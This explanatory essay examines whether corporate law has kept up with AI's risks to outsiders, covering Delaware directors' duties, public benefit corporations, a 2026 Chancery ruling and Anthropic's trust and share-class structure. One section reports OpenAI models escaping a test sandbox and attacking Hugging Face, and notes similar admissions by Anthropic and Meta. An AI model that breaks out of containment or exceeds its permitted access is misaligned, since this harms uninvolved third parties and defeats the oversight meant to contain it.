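# Has corporate law kept pace with AI's risks to outsiders, and can companies' own governance make up the difference?

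## The claim that law lags behind AI, and how company law treats harm to outsiders

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In September 2023 it published a description of its corporate governance, the rules that determine who runs a company and to whom they answer. It was already a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' returns. It was also giving five trustees with no financial interest in the company the power to choose a growing share of its board.

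Anthropic argued that AI is advancing so fast that the laws and social norms restraining other businesses with large effects on outsiders "have yet to catch up with AI". It concluded that it should adjust its own governance to meet the challenge. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, attributes the same premise to the company's founders, but the three were Anthropic's outside lawyers, so the paper is hardly independent support for it.

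As a description of September 2023 the premise had a good deal behind it. American developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that July, and the European Union did not pass its AI Act until May 2024, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recount. They also suggest why rules might trail the technology: regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, and the risks change quickly. (They list these as assumptions behind their advice, and do not try to prove them.)

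Someone can agree that law lags behind AI without concluding that companies' own governance should fill the gap. If outside law is missing, the obvious remedy is to write some, and a company's rearrangement of its own board may look like a poor substitute. Someone can also want companies to handle the problem without thinking that the law is behind. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, holds that AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves and considers the current warnings close to panic, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, directly disputes the claim that the law lags. When he announced a suit against OpenAI, he said that nobody is above the law because their technology is new, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*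 (2026).

A lag in the law would not by itself show that companies' own governance can make up the difference. A company's internal rules would also have to hold when following them costs money, and somebody would have to be able to enforce them. Anthropic did not claim to have shown either. It called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to offer it as a model for others.

### Externalities and the break-in at Hugging Face

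The argument relies on the economic concept of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the transaction causing it. Anthropic gives the examples of factory pollution, the risk that banks pose to the financial system, and research that benefits whole industries beyond the company paying for it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public has no contract with it and so cannot charge it for the harm it causes them. Anthropic concludes that the larger the externalities, the less one should expect ordinary corporate governance to serve the public. A "high-externality" business activity is one whose possible effects on outsiders are large compared with what its owners stand to gain or lose.

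In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the Delaware judge J. Travis Laster (2024) illustrates the incentive to harm outsiders with a factory that can choose between a cheap, dirty process and a more expensive, cleaner one. The owners keep all the extra profit from the dirty process, while the damage spreads over the whole neighbourhood. To use invented numbers, suppose the dirty process saves $1 million a year and does $5 million of damage, of which the owners, who live nearby, bear 1%, or $50,000. The owners come out $950,000 ahead, so the choice is easy for them, even though their neighbours lose $4.95 million and the town as a whole is $4 million worse off.

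In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into an outside company, Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and they escaped an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that they were its own. According to OpenAI, the models were trying to solve the test and had no malicious aim. A later review by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that roughly 700 agents (copies of the models acting on their own) directly attacked Hugging Face, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents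 attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Hugging Face had no part in the decision to run the test. It still had to rebuild compromised systems, replace credentials, bring in outside forensic specialists and ask its users to check their own accounts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruders reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its platform. Hugging Face was not the only outsider affected. Forlini reports that OpenAI's models broke into four accounts across four publicly available services.

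OpenAI bore some of the cost itself. Outside experts estimated that its investigation used between $4 million and $15 million of computing, and OpenAI expected its new safeguards to add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI maintained that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to this one incident. It was much less clear what OpenAI owed Hugging Face, the company it had harmed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, began with requests rather than a lawsuit. He asked OpenAI to publish the records of what its agents had done and to commit $100 million of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*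 noted that in late July OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request.

The textbook definition of an externality does not quite fit this case because there was no transaction between a buyer and a seller. The harm came from a test, not from a product in a customer's hands. Laster's broader definition, an effect of an activity that the activity's cost does not reflect, does cover it. The damage was also small compared with the national security risks and threats to humanity that Anthropic wrote about in 2023. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said that their own systems, like OpenAI's, hacked into places where they should not have been.

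### To whom directors answer

Most large American companies incorporate in the state of Delaware, so its law supplies the usual default. A board of directors manages the company or oversees those who do. The holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, with or without cause, under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, though there are exceptions, for instance where directors serve staggered terms. Stockholders also elect the directors and can sue them for failing in their duties. Anthropic stresses that these rights belong to stockholders alone, and adds that directors often receive part of their pay in shares. (Creditors can step into the stockholders' place in court if the company becomes insolvent, a small qualification.)

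If an ordinary company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had no vote on that company's board and no right to claim that the directors had governed badly. OpenAI's board is not an ordinary one, but a redesign would have to change these default rules. An injured outsider can still sue the company itself for the damage under the general law of liability, as a neighbour can sue a polluting factory. But that right gives the outsider no say in how the company behaves beforehand.

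Directors owe the company and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Care means informing themselves properly before they decide, though courts generally intervene only for gross negligence. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company's interests, not their own. Under the business judgment rule, a court does not second-guess an informed decision that directors made in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* calls this rule the centrepiece of the state's corporation law. Where outsiders are at risk, the rule protects a board that pays for a year of extra safety testing because it judges this good for the company, and it generally also protects a board that considers the same testing and decides against it.

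The duty of loyalty forbids directors to have a company break the law to make money, and requires them to try in good faith to see that it has policies for complying with the rules that govern its business. A new environmental or safety statute therefore changes what directors owe their own company as well as what the company owes the public. Sarro and Waitzer (2026), in *Coming Disruptions in Corporate Law*, go further and argue that corporate law can no longer be treated as isolated from these other bodies of law. The link between directors' duties and outside law strengthens Anthropic's premise, because where no outside rule exists, directors have no corresponding duty to seek compliance.

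A court might try to close that gap by reading the public's interest into fiduciary duty. James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to do roughly this. He argued that most investors hold shares in many companies, so their fortunes follow the whole economy, and directors who serve "stockholders" should avoid profits that come at the economy's expense. Laster dismissed the case in April 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in the particular company the directors serve. McRitchie's version would not have reliably protected the public, because investors who own shares in every firm in an industry might gain if all of those firms produced less and charged more, which would leave customers worse off.

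Laster called externalities a serious concern and McRitchie's strongest argument, but held that the effective tools for dealing with them lie outside corporate law, in regulation and other statutes. He relied on articles by Leo Strine, a former Chief Justice of Delaware, while noting that Strine has shown more sympathy since retirement for reformers who also want to use corporate law. The opinion also leaves founders free to write different duties into the company's charter if they want directors to serve wider interests, which matters for Anthropic's inference. Even without such a clause, directors may consider effects on society where these bear on the company's long-term value. By default, then, directors have room to reduce harm to outsiders but owe stockholders no duty to do so for the outsiders' sake, a position summarized in the title of *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware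 Law of Externalities* (2024).

The remaining part of the default is limited liability. Stockholders can lose what they invested in a company, but they do not owe its debts. This allows people to put money into businesses they do not run, and few large companies could exist without it. It also caps what victims can recover. For example, a company with $10 billion in assets might run a project with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can pay at most $10 billion if the worst happens, so its expected bill is only $100 million, a hundredth of the expected damage. Victims or taxpayers bear the rest. The cap may never matter for a spill or a fire, but it would matter a great deal for the extreme events that worry Anthropic.

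### What restrains other dangerous industries

Strine (2024), in *The Governance of Corporate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that companies have used society-changing inventions before. That experience has produced a range of methods for restraining companies. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with several such industries, including nuclear power and aviation. Banking is also comparable because its failures spread so far beyond its customers. The constraints on these three industries fall into five kinds.

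| Constraint | Nuclear power | Banking | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before operating | A licence for each reactor | A charter or licence before taking deposits | Certificates for aircraft designs, airlines and pilots |
| Continuing inspection | Government inspectors at the plants | Examiners with access to the books | Audits by safety authorities |
| Liability backed by insurance or capital | Compulsory insurance, with a cap on liability | Minimum capital and deposit insurance | Compulsory insurance for airlines |
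| Compulsory accident reports | Notice of safety events to the regulator | Regular financial returns and notice of serious computer incidents | Notice of accidents to official investigators |
| Professional norms | A safety culture among operators | Codes of conduct and accounting standards | Training, and a habit of reporting near misses |

Permission and inspection work before anyone gets hurt. In aviation, they depend heavily on paperwork. Aircraft software has to meet a standard that makes developers document and trace their work throughout the software's life, so that American and European authorities can audit it. Kierans and colleagues contend that this has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about who is liable. That is plausible, though they assert it more than they demonstrate it.

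Liability applies after harm is done, though the fear of it can also deter harm beforehand. Limited liability puts a ceiling on what victims can recover, which insurance and capital address imperfectly by putting money behind a company's promise to pay. America's Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Victims can expect quick payment up to that amount, but the cap does not limit the damage an accident can do. AI raises a different problem, because some kinds of liability require proof that somebody knew of a danger or intended harm. An AI system may do damage without anyone having done either, and *AI Accountability from the Outside In* warns of gaps in accountability as a result.

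Courts can sometimes move ahead of legislatures. In a 1932 American case that Kierans and colleagues cite, the court held that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of the duty of care, even though tugboats commonly went without one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost for lack of one. Common practice in an industry therefore does not settle what counts as reasonable, and a judge could apply the same reasoning to an AI developer that skipped a cheap precaution. The case is some evidence against the idea that old law cannot deal with new technology, but this reasoning only helps after a loss has occurred.

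Professional norms are the hardest of the constraints to measure, and without them the others can become mere formalities. Japan had nuclear regulation and formal compliance procedures before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Researchers cited by Kierans and colleagues found that serious safety problems persisted despite these, because the system encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge. Banking likewise had charters, examiners and capital rules before the financial crisis of 2008. The older industries are therefore a fair but imperfect standard for AI.

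The law may have caught up on some of the five constraints but not on others. A developer might have to report every serious accident but need nobody's permission to train a model, or might face large claims for damages with no insurance to cover them.

People who take AI's risks to outsiders seriously disagree about where to address them. Anthropic and the lawyers who advised it hold that a company can change its own governance so that its directors answer to someone besides investors. Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, argues that corporate law already regulates AI through the forms that companies take, directors' duty to oversee risks and the rules on what companies must disclose to investors. Sceptics doubt either that mission guardians, the people with power to put a company's stated mission above its investors' wishes, will use that power or that anyone can hold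 them to account if they do. Advocates of new law want binding rules from outside the company, and Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, looks to the record of earlier transformative technologies for policies that would keep AI's benefits much greater than its harm.

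## The case for building a public purpose into the company

Anthropic's argument for redesign starts from the public's weak bargaining position. A bank that rents an AI model can refuse to sign a contract until the developer accepts its security terms, but outsiders have no contract with the developer to negotiate.

Lawyers have long argued over whether directors of an ordinary company may put the public ahead of stockholders. Anthropic declined to take a side, but it argued that even directors who are legally free to protect the public have strong personal reasons to please investors, because they answer only to stockholders.

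A hypothetical example shows why Anthropic expected this default to serve the public worse as the effects on outsiders grow. Suppose that releasing a model a few months early would earn a company's owners $1 billion. A board that looks only at the owners' gain will release the model whether the expected harm to outsiders is $10 million or $20 billion. In the first case society still comes out ahead, but in the second it loses $19 billion. The board makes the wrong decision whenever the owners gain something but less than everybody else loses, and this happens more often as the possible harm grows. The board would also turn down a project that cost the owners $50 million and was worth billions to medicine.

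Anthropic concluded that it should change what its directors may consider, which the public benefit corporation form does, and also whom they answer to. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect a majority of the board.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales offer a reason for companies to do this job even when a legislature could. As the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarizes their argument, governments cannot write rules that make companies pay for every harm, and avoiding a harm is sometimes much cheaper than undoing it. Leaving coal unburned, for instance, is more efficient than removing the pollution from the air afterwards. If they are right, a company's internal decisions would still matter after the law caught up. That would make their case for redesign stronger than Anthropic's, which depends on a delay that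 legislatures could end.

Anthropic did not expect profit and the public good to conflict often. Its outside lawyers, Morley and colleagues, report that the founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. The redesign was meant for extreme events, such as a choice between being first to market and delaying a model to check it for catastrophic risks. The founders' belief probably made the redesign easier for investors to accept, but it also makes the redesign harder to judge, because directors who think the mission depends on staying at the frontier can defend almost any profitable release as serving the mission.

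### What the public benefit corporation changes

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, according to a Reuters explainer carried by CNA. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the company's charter to name at least one specific public benefit, which can be almost any good effect, or reduction of a bad one, on people or interests other than the stockholders. The eyewear company Warby Parker promises to promote access to vision care. Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". That wording is broad enough that two directors could both cite it while disagreeing about whether to release a model.

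The central duty is in section 365(a) of the Delaware Code, which requires directors to run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The section does not rank or weight these interests. A board deciding whether to release a model that would earn money, help medical researchers and make cyberattacks easier must consider all of these effects, but the law does not specify how much risk to the public a given profit can justify.

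Section 365(b) protects the directors who do the balancing. They satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe this safe harbor as a business judgment rule written into statute. Although directors must weigh the public's interests, the same section provides that they owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit or the company's effects on them.

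Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing investors' interests against those of others. A director with a fortune in Anthropic shares could therefore count as "disinterested" while voting on a release that would raise the share price. Anthropic had listed payment in shares among directors' incentives to favour investors, and the new legal form does not remove that incentive.

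Delaware companies can adopt charter clauses that free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal or bad-faith ones. Under Section 365(c), if a director without a conflict fails to balance the three interests, that failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for the purposes of such a clause unless the charter provides otherwise.

At least every two years, the company must also give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must cover the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. Because the board both chooses the standards and judges the company by them, an AI developer might count the scientists who use its models without measuring how often its agents escape from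 test environments.

The law does not require the company to publish the statement or have it independently audited. A charter can require more, including publication and certification by an outside body, and some companies seek certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses social and environmental practices. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) warns boards not to treat the statement as a marketing exercise.

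### A student lender and the duty to get the best price

For years hardly any court decisions showed how these provisions would work. The online marketplace Etsy in 2017 cited legal uncertainty as one reason for not becoming a public benefit corporation. On 29 July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery gave the first written ruling on the duties of such a company's directors when control of it changes hands, in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026).

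The company was MPower Financing, which lends to international students. It had issued more than $600 million in loans and in late 2024 seemed to be heading toward profitability. But its loan agreements required it to hold $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it had tried and failed to raise money by selling shares. Tilden Park and King Street, two investment funds that were already major lenders to MPower, first offered to lend another $15 million. The day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million on the condition that they could convert the nearly $109 million MPower already owed them into shares at $2.04 each. The final terms raised the share price to $2.25 and the new loan to about $28 million.

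Investors valued MPower's shares at $15.50 each in its previous funding round, in 2021. At that price, $109 million would have bought about 7 million shares, while at $2.25 it would buy about 48 million. The two funds owned roughly a quarter of the common stock before the deal and would own nearly 85% after the conversion, reducing everyone else's stake from 74.5% to about 15%.

The board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no personal interest in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser and looked for less dilutive offers. According to the complaint, whose factual claims Cook had to accept at that stage, the chief executive and the company's lawyer recommended a stockholder vote. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board asking for one. The committee approved the deal in March 2025 without a vote, and a group of stockholders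 sued, arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better offer.

At an ordinary company, the dispute would have centred on *Revlon*, a 1986 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court. Directors usually have wide freedom to decide how to build the company's value over the long run, but once they decide to sell control, they must seek the best price reasonably available to the stockholders. An article by Leo Strine, the former chief justice, which Cook quotes, says the board cannot then consider which bidder would treat employees, customers or society best, unless some other law requires it to. Courts also review such sales more strictly than they would under the business judgment rule, because a sale can tempt directors and their advisers to put themselves first. Under this "enhanced scrutiny", the judge asks whether the directors' aim and the way they pursued it were both reasonable.

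Earlier Delaware decisions often did not clearly distinguish what *Revlon* requires of directors from how closely it requires courts to review their conduct. Cook separated the two. Directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to put the highest price above all else, because the statute requires them to balance it against other interests. Cook did not decide whether courts should still apply a form of enhanced scrutiny to that balancing, asking whether it was reasonable, or how strictly they should test whether directors were "informed" when control changes hands.

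The safe harbor was enough to end the case. The stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they had no facts showing gross negligence. Their complaint attacked only the search for a better price, which concerns just one of the interests that directors must balance. The deal was also not a pure waste of MPower's assets, since the company had received money it urgently needed. Morrison Foerster notes that later courts need not follow the discussion of *Revlon*, because the result did not depend on it, but the firm considers the discussion an important signal.

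The ruling is good evidence that the form gives directors legal freedom, but much weaker evidence that the public gains from it. The complaint used the words "public benefit" once, to describe MPower's type of company. When the stockholders later argued that the committee had not balanced anything, Cook replied that they had raised this too late and offered no supporting facts, though they could have asked to inspect the company's records. The directors therefore never had to show that they had considered the students. The protection was meant for boards that put the public first, but here it covered a board that had handed control to two lenders. That may still have been the right decision for a company about to breach its loan terms.

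### How much the form adds

The law firm Wachtell Lipton concluded in *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that directors of these companies "can and must" balance the three interests. But the statutory duty to do so restricts the outcome very little. For example, an AI company's safety staff might warn the board in writing that a new model could help criminals attack hospitals, and that a three-month delay would cost $2 billion. Leaving aside any other law that the release might break, a disinterested board that studies the warning is within the safe harbor whether it votes to delay or to release.

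The requirement that a person of sound judgment could approve the decision does little to protect the public either. Cook read it as a test for waste, which a decision fails only if the company gets essentially nothing for what it gives up. A release that earns $2 billion would pass that test however much it harmed outsiders. The National Law Review advises boards to keep minutes showing that they considered all three interests. Such minutes can show that directors discussed the public's interest, but not that they gave it much weight.

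Anthropic itself makes no firmer promise in the prospectus it published in October 2026 for its planned share offering. The company wrote that it "cannot assure" investors that it will achieve its stated purpose (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). CNA reports that it also warned that its board might not resolve conflicts between the three interests in stockholders' favour. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so neither statement is much evidence of Anthropic's intentions. But both accurately describe the legal form, under which neither investors nor the public can count on their interests prevailing.

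If the public benefit corporation form mainly gives directors permission to consider outsiders, it may add little. Scholars cited in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* consider it close to redundant because the business judgment rule already protects an ordinary board that takes outsiders into account. But ordinary directors can justify helping outsiders only as a way to make the company more valuable, while directors of a public benefit corporation can do it for the outsiders' own sake. For everyday decisions, the scholars' objection still seems largely right, since a board can defend nearly any precaution as good for the company's reputation.

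In a sale, ordinary directors can no longer cite the company's long-term value as a reason to accept less money. Suppose one bidder offers $100 billion for an AI company and would keep its safety testing, while another offers $110 billion and would scrap it. Ordinary directors who have decided to sell for cash must generally take the second offer if it is equally certain to go through. Directors of a public benefit corporation may accept either. Some practitioners call this corporate form a "sweet pill" because it gives a board grounds to reject a high bid from an unsuitable buyer.

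Stavros Gadinis, the law professor who argues that corporate law already regulates AI, also thinks a company's legal form matters. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, he gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, he says, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. This somewhat overstates the law. The *Revlon* duty generally arises only when a board decides to sell or give up control, so the board of an ordinary company has more room to refuse than his example suggests. A public benefit charter would still have given Twitter's directors a firmer basis for refusing.

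The prospect of a sale can also change how a company behaves even if no one buys it. Hart and Zingales describe a bidder who plans to raise profits by making a clean company dirty. Suppose, for illustration, that the bidder offers $12 for shares worth $10. Someone who owns 100 of a billion shares gains $200 by accepting, and knows that refusing will almost certainly not stop the takeover. Even stockholders who would prefer a clean company may therefore sell. Directors who want to keep control then have a reason to make the company dirtier before a bidder arrives. This is one source of what Hart and Zingales call "amoral drift", the tendency of companies to shed social commitments under market pressure.

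Even in a sale, though, the form's advantage has narrowed. An ordinary company can use its charter to change its directors' duties, including the duty to get the best price, although Mondaq cautions that there may be limits. Greco and Guarnera point out that, since Delaware amended its corporation law in 2025, a different safe harbor may also protect ordinary boards. It can cover a sale of control that disinterested directors approve in good faith and without gross negligence. Cook would "almost certainly" have dismissed the MPower case on that ground too, so an ordinary company with the same facts might also have won. The two kinds of director still have different duties, even if a court is unlikely to punish either. The difference matters most for conscientious directors, who follow their lawyers' advice about what the law requires.

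The form also doesn't change who elects the directors. If a cautious board gave up $2 billion to delay a model, stockholders who disliked the decision could elect new directors, who could lawfully strike the opposite balance. In 2023, Anthropic said it valued the freedom the form gave its board, but acknowledged that the form did not make directors accountable to anyone besides stockholders or align their incentives with the public's interests. Morley and colleagues describe becoming a public benefit corporation as only the company's first step. Anthropic also wanted what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one that could vote in director elections but had no financial reason to use its votes for profit.

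## How Anthropic's trust and share classes divide control

Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to be a different kind of stockholder. The Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which are worth almost nothing as an investment because, as Morley and colleagues explain, they are few and have only small economic rights. Their value lies in the power to elect directors. Under the 2023 design, the Trust could elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed and the company raised more money. Anthropic reserved one of the other seats for investors who joined in its 2023 funding round or later.

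Most trusts benefit particular people, who can sue if the trustees mismanage the trust. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form Delaware law allows, so its trustees must pursue an aim instead. They must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines profit with its public mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects, which is also the company's own aim. The trustees are therefore responsible for more than safety, and one who sought only to stop the company making money would breach the trust's terms.

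Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, who had no financial stake in the company, after what Anthropic described as a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety. (A Delaware trust institution also serves as an administrative trustee, with narrow duties that keep the arrangement under Delaware law.) The trustees choose their own successors but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Each term lasts one year, so the trustees can drop a colleague for disagreeing with the rest as well as for doing the job badly.

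The trust has a right to advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly change the company or its business. The trustees can also ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse if, for instance, complying would reveal customers' confidential information or involve an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. These exceptions seem reasonable in a normal year, but they would matter more in a dispute, when the company would presumably decide, at least at first, whether one applied.

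A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue negligent trustees, so someone else needs that right. Anthropic's trust agreement gives it to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Neither obviously represents the public. They would have a strong reason to sue trustees whose excessive caution cost the company money, but would probably be content with trustees who approved everything.

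### How stockholders could overrule the trustees

Anthropic was not sure it had got the design right, so it left several ways to change it. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on an amendment, as could the trustees and the directors until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and said the required majority would rise as the trust's power grew, but it gave no numbers in its announcement.

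The numbers became public in 2024, when the blog AI Lab Watch obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and discussed it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could reach the threshold either with 75% of the voting shares in a single vote, excluding the trust's own shares, or with separate majorities of the founders' voting stock, the preferred shares from the company's first funding round, and the voting preferred shares from later rounds. In November 2025, a year after the trust became entitled to its third seat, the single-vote requirement rose to 85%. The separate requirements became 75% of the founders' stock, 75% of the later preferred shares, and 50% of the first-round shares.

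The founders were therefore well protected against an override they disliked. If seven founders held equal amounts of the founders' stock, any two could block the route that required separate majorities, because the other five would hold only 71% of that stock. Investors could still try the single vote, but they would lose if the founders and their allies held more than 15% of all votes.

Amending these parts of the charter also required the approval of at least 75% of the board, or four directors on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of its own choices would have had to vote to weaken it. The charter therefore appears to protect the trustees well, but Anthropic's public description of the failsafe mentioned only stockholders. The AI Lab Watch post raises the possibility that the description referred to a different document, the trust agreement, which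 Anthropic had not published. An override in that agreement might not have needed the board's approval.

The post's author also worried that the company or its stockholders could use their right to enforce the trust to subvert it. After an independent person said that this right is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trust breaks its rules, the author became less worried and tentatively came to see the voting thresholds as reasonable too. According to Fortune (2026), the scholars Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design to OpenAI's partly because investors can end the trust.

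### The share classes at the stock-market listing

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the company had enlarged its board to seven seats and divided its common stock into five classes. The trust elects and removes four directors, and the holders of the founders' share and the public shares elect the other three. Two of those three are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair. Anthropic had not yet named the third when Reuters saw a draft prospectus in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

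Seven of Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters through a single Class F share, held by a company called Founder LLC, of which they are the members. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can direct the whole 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The percentage stays the same however many new shares Anthropic issues.

Public investors buy Class A shares, which have one vote each and a normal claim on the company's profits. Together, these shares carry the remaining 49.9% of the votes. Class N shares mostly go to strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google, and generally have no votes. They become Class A shares if the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, according to Financial Express, so a partner cannot gain votes by keeping them. Amazon and Google each own more than 5% of Anthropic, a stake that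 would be worth over $75 billion at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion.

Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which have no financial value and vote only on a few special matters, including the one most important to the trust. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the registration document that contains the prospectus, notes that employees receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

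Each founder's influence far exceeds their financial stake. Tom Brown, who oversees Anthropic's computing, owned shares worth about $24 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, or about 1.6% of the company, according to the Greek news site iefimerida's *Πόσο πλούσιοι θα γίνουν οι 7 συνιδρυτές της Anthropic*. The other six each own nearly as much, so the seven together own roughly 11%. Four founders with perhaps 6% of the stock between them can therefore outvote everyone else on general matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* partly attributes the special share to this even split, since the founders would otherwise have had only limited influence after the public bought shares.

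The founders' control can end, though it may take a long time. A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". The Class F share begins to expire when two or fewer founders or their successors remain, so five of the original seven would first have to lose membership without being succeeded. A transition period then follows. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely.

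Once the Class F share is gone, the employees' Class E shares also expire, and the board divides into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms. A Reuters report on KSL's site says companies once commonly used this structure against hostile takeovers. Public stockholders would then presumably decide general votes, including the elections for the three seats outside the trust's control, but they could replace only some of those directors in a given year. The trust would become the strongest power in the company, because stockholders could never elect a majority of the board as long as the trust kept its share.

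### Whether the override survived

The stockholder override survived the listing, but the main power to use it has moved to the founders and employees, who Mowshowitz concludes can together overrule the trust. In 2023 Anthropic's lawyers described the override as a safeguard for stockholders, most of whom were then venture investors and large companies. It now looks more like a safeguard for the people who run and staff Anthropic. The founders cannot use it alone, so the employees are an important check on them.

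The prospectus also covers what happens if the trust loses its Class T share. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the share, KSL reports, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. Anthropic said these arrangements were meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The fallback is weak because it would protect the public only through the balancing duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation.

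The table sets out who would probably win five kinds of dispute under the structure at the listing.

| Decision | Who prevails | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary stockholder proposal | Any four of the seven founders | Little, until the Class F share expires |
| Replacing the chief executive | The trust's four directors, if they vote together | Whether all four would act against the founders |
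| A merger | The founders and the trust's directors can each probably block it; neither can push it through alone | Whether a particular deal would also need the employees' votes |
| Releasing a dangerous model | The board, if the question reaches it | The prospectus does not make clear who has the final say |
| Abolishing the trust | Probably the founders and employees together | Whether employees would side with the founders |

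Four founders can defeat an ordinary stockholder proposal by 50.1% to 49.9%, even if every public stockholder votes for it. A pension fund might, for example, ask Anthropic to publish every case in which one of its agents escapes a test environment. The trust has no vote on such a proposal. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they cannot change the result of such a vote "regardless of how they vote".

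Delaware law normally requires both the board and the stockholders to approve a merger, so the trust's four directors could block one on the board and the founders could probably block it in the stockholder vote. A bidder who went around the board and bought every Class A share would still hold less than half of the general votes. Anthropic acknowledged that its structure could obstruct mergers and takeover offers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. This gives outsiders some protection from a buyer who wants to scrap the company's safety work, since the highest bid would not be enough to take control, but a buyer who wants to improve that work would also need the founders' agreement.

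### Dismissing the chief executive or stopping a release

Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss anyone themselves, but they choose most of the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. If their directors refused to act, the trustees could replace them with people who would. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying in 2023 that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President" or any other employee, even after it had appointed three of the five directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus either.

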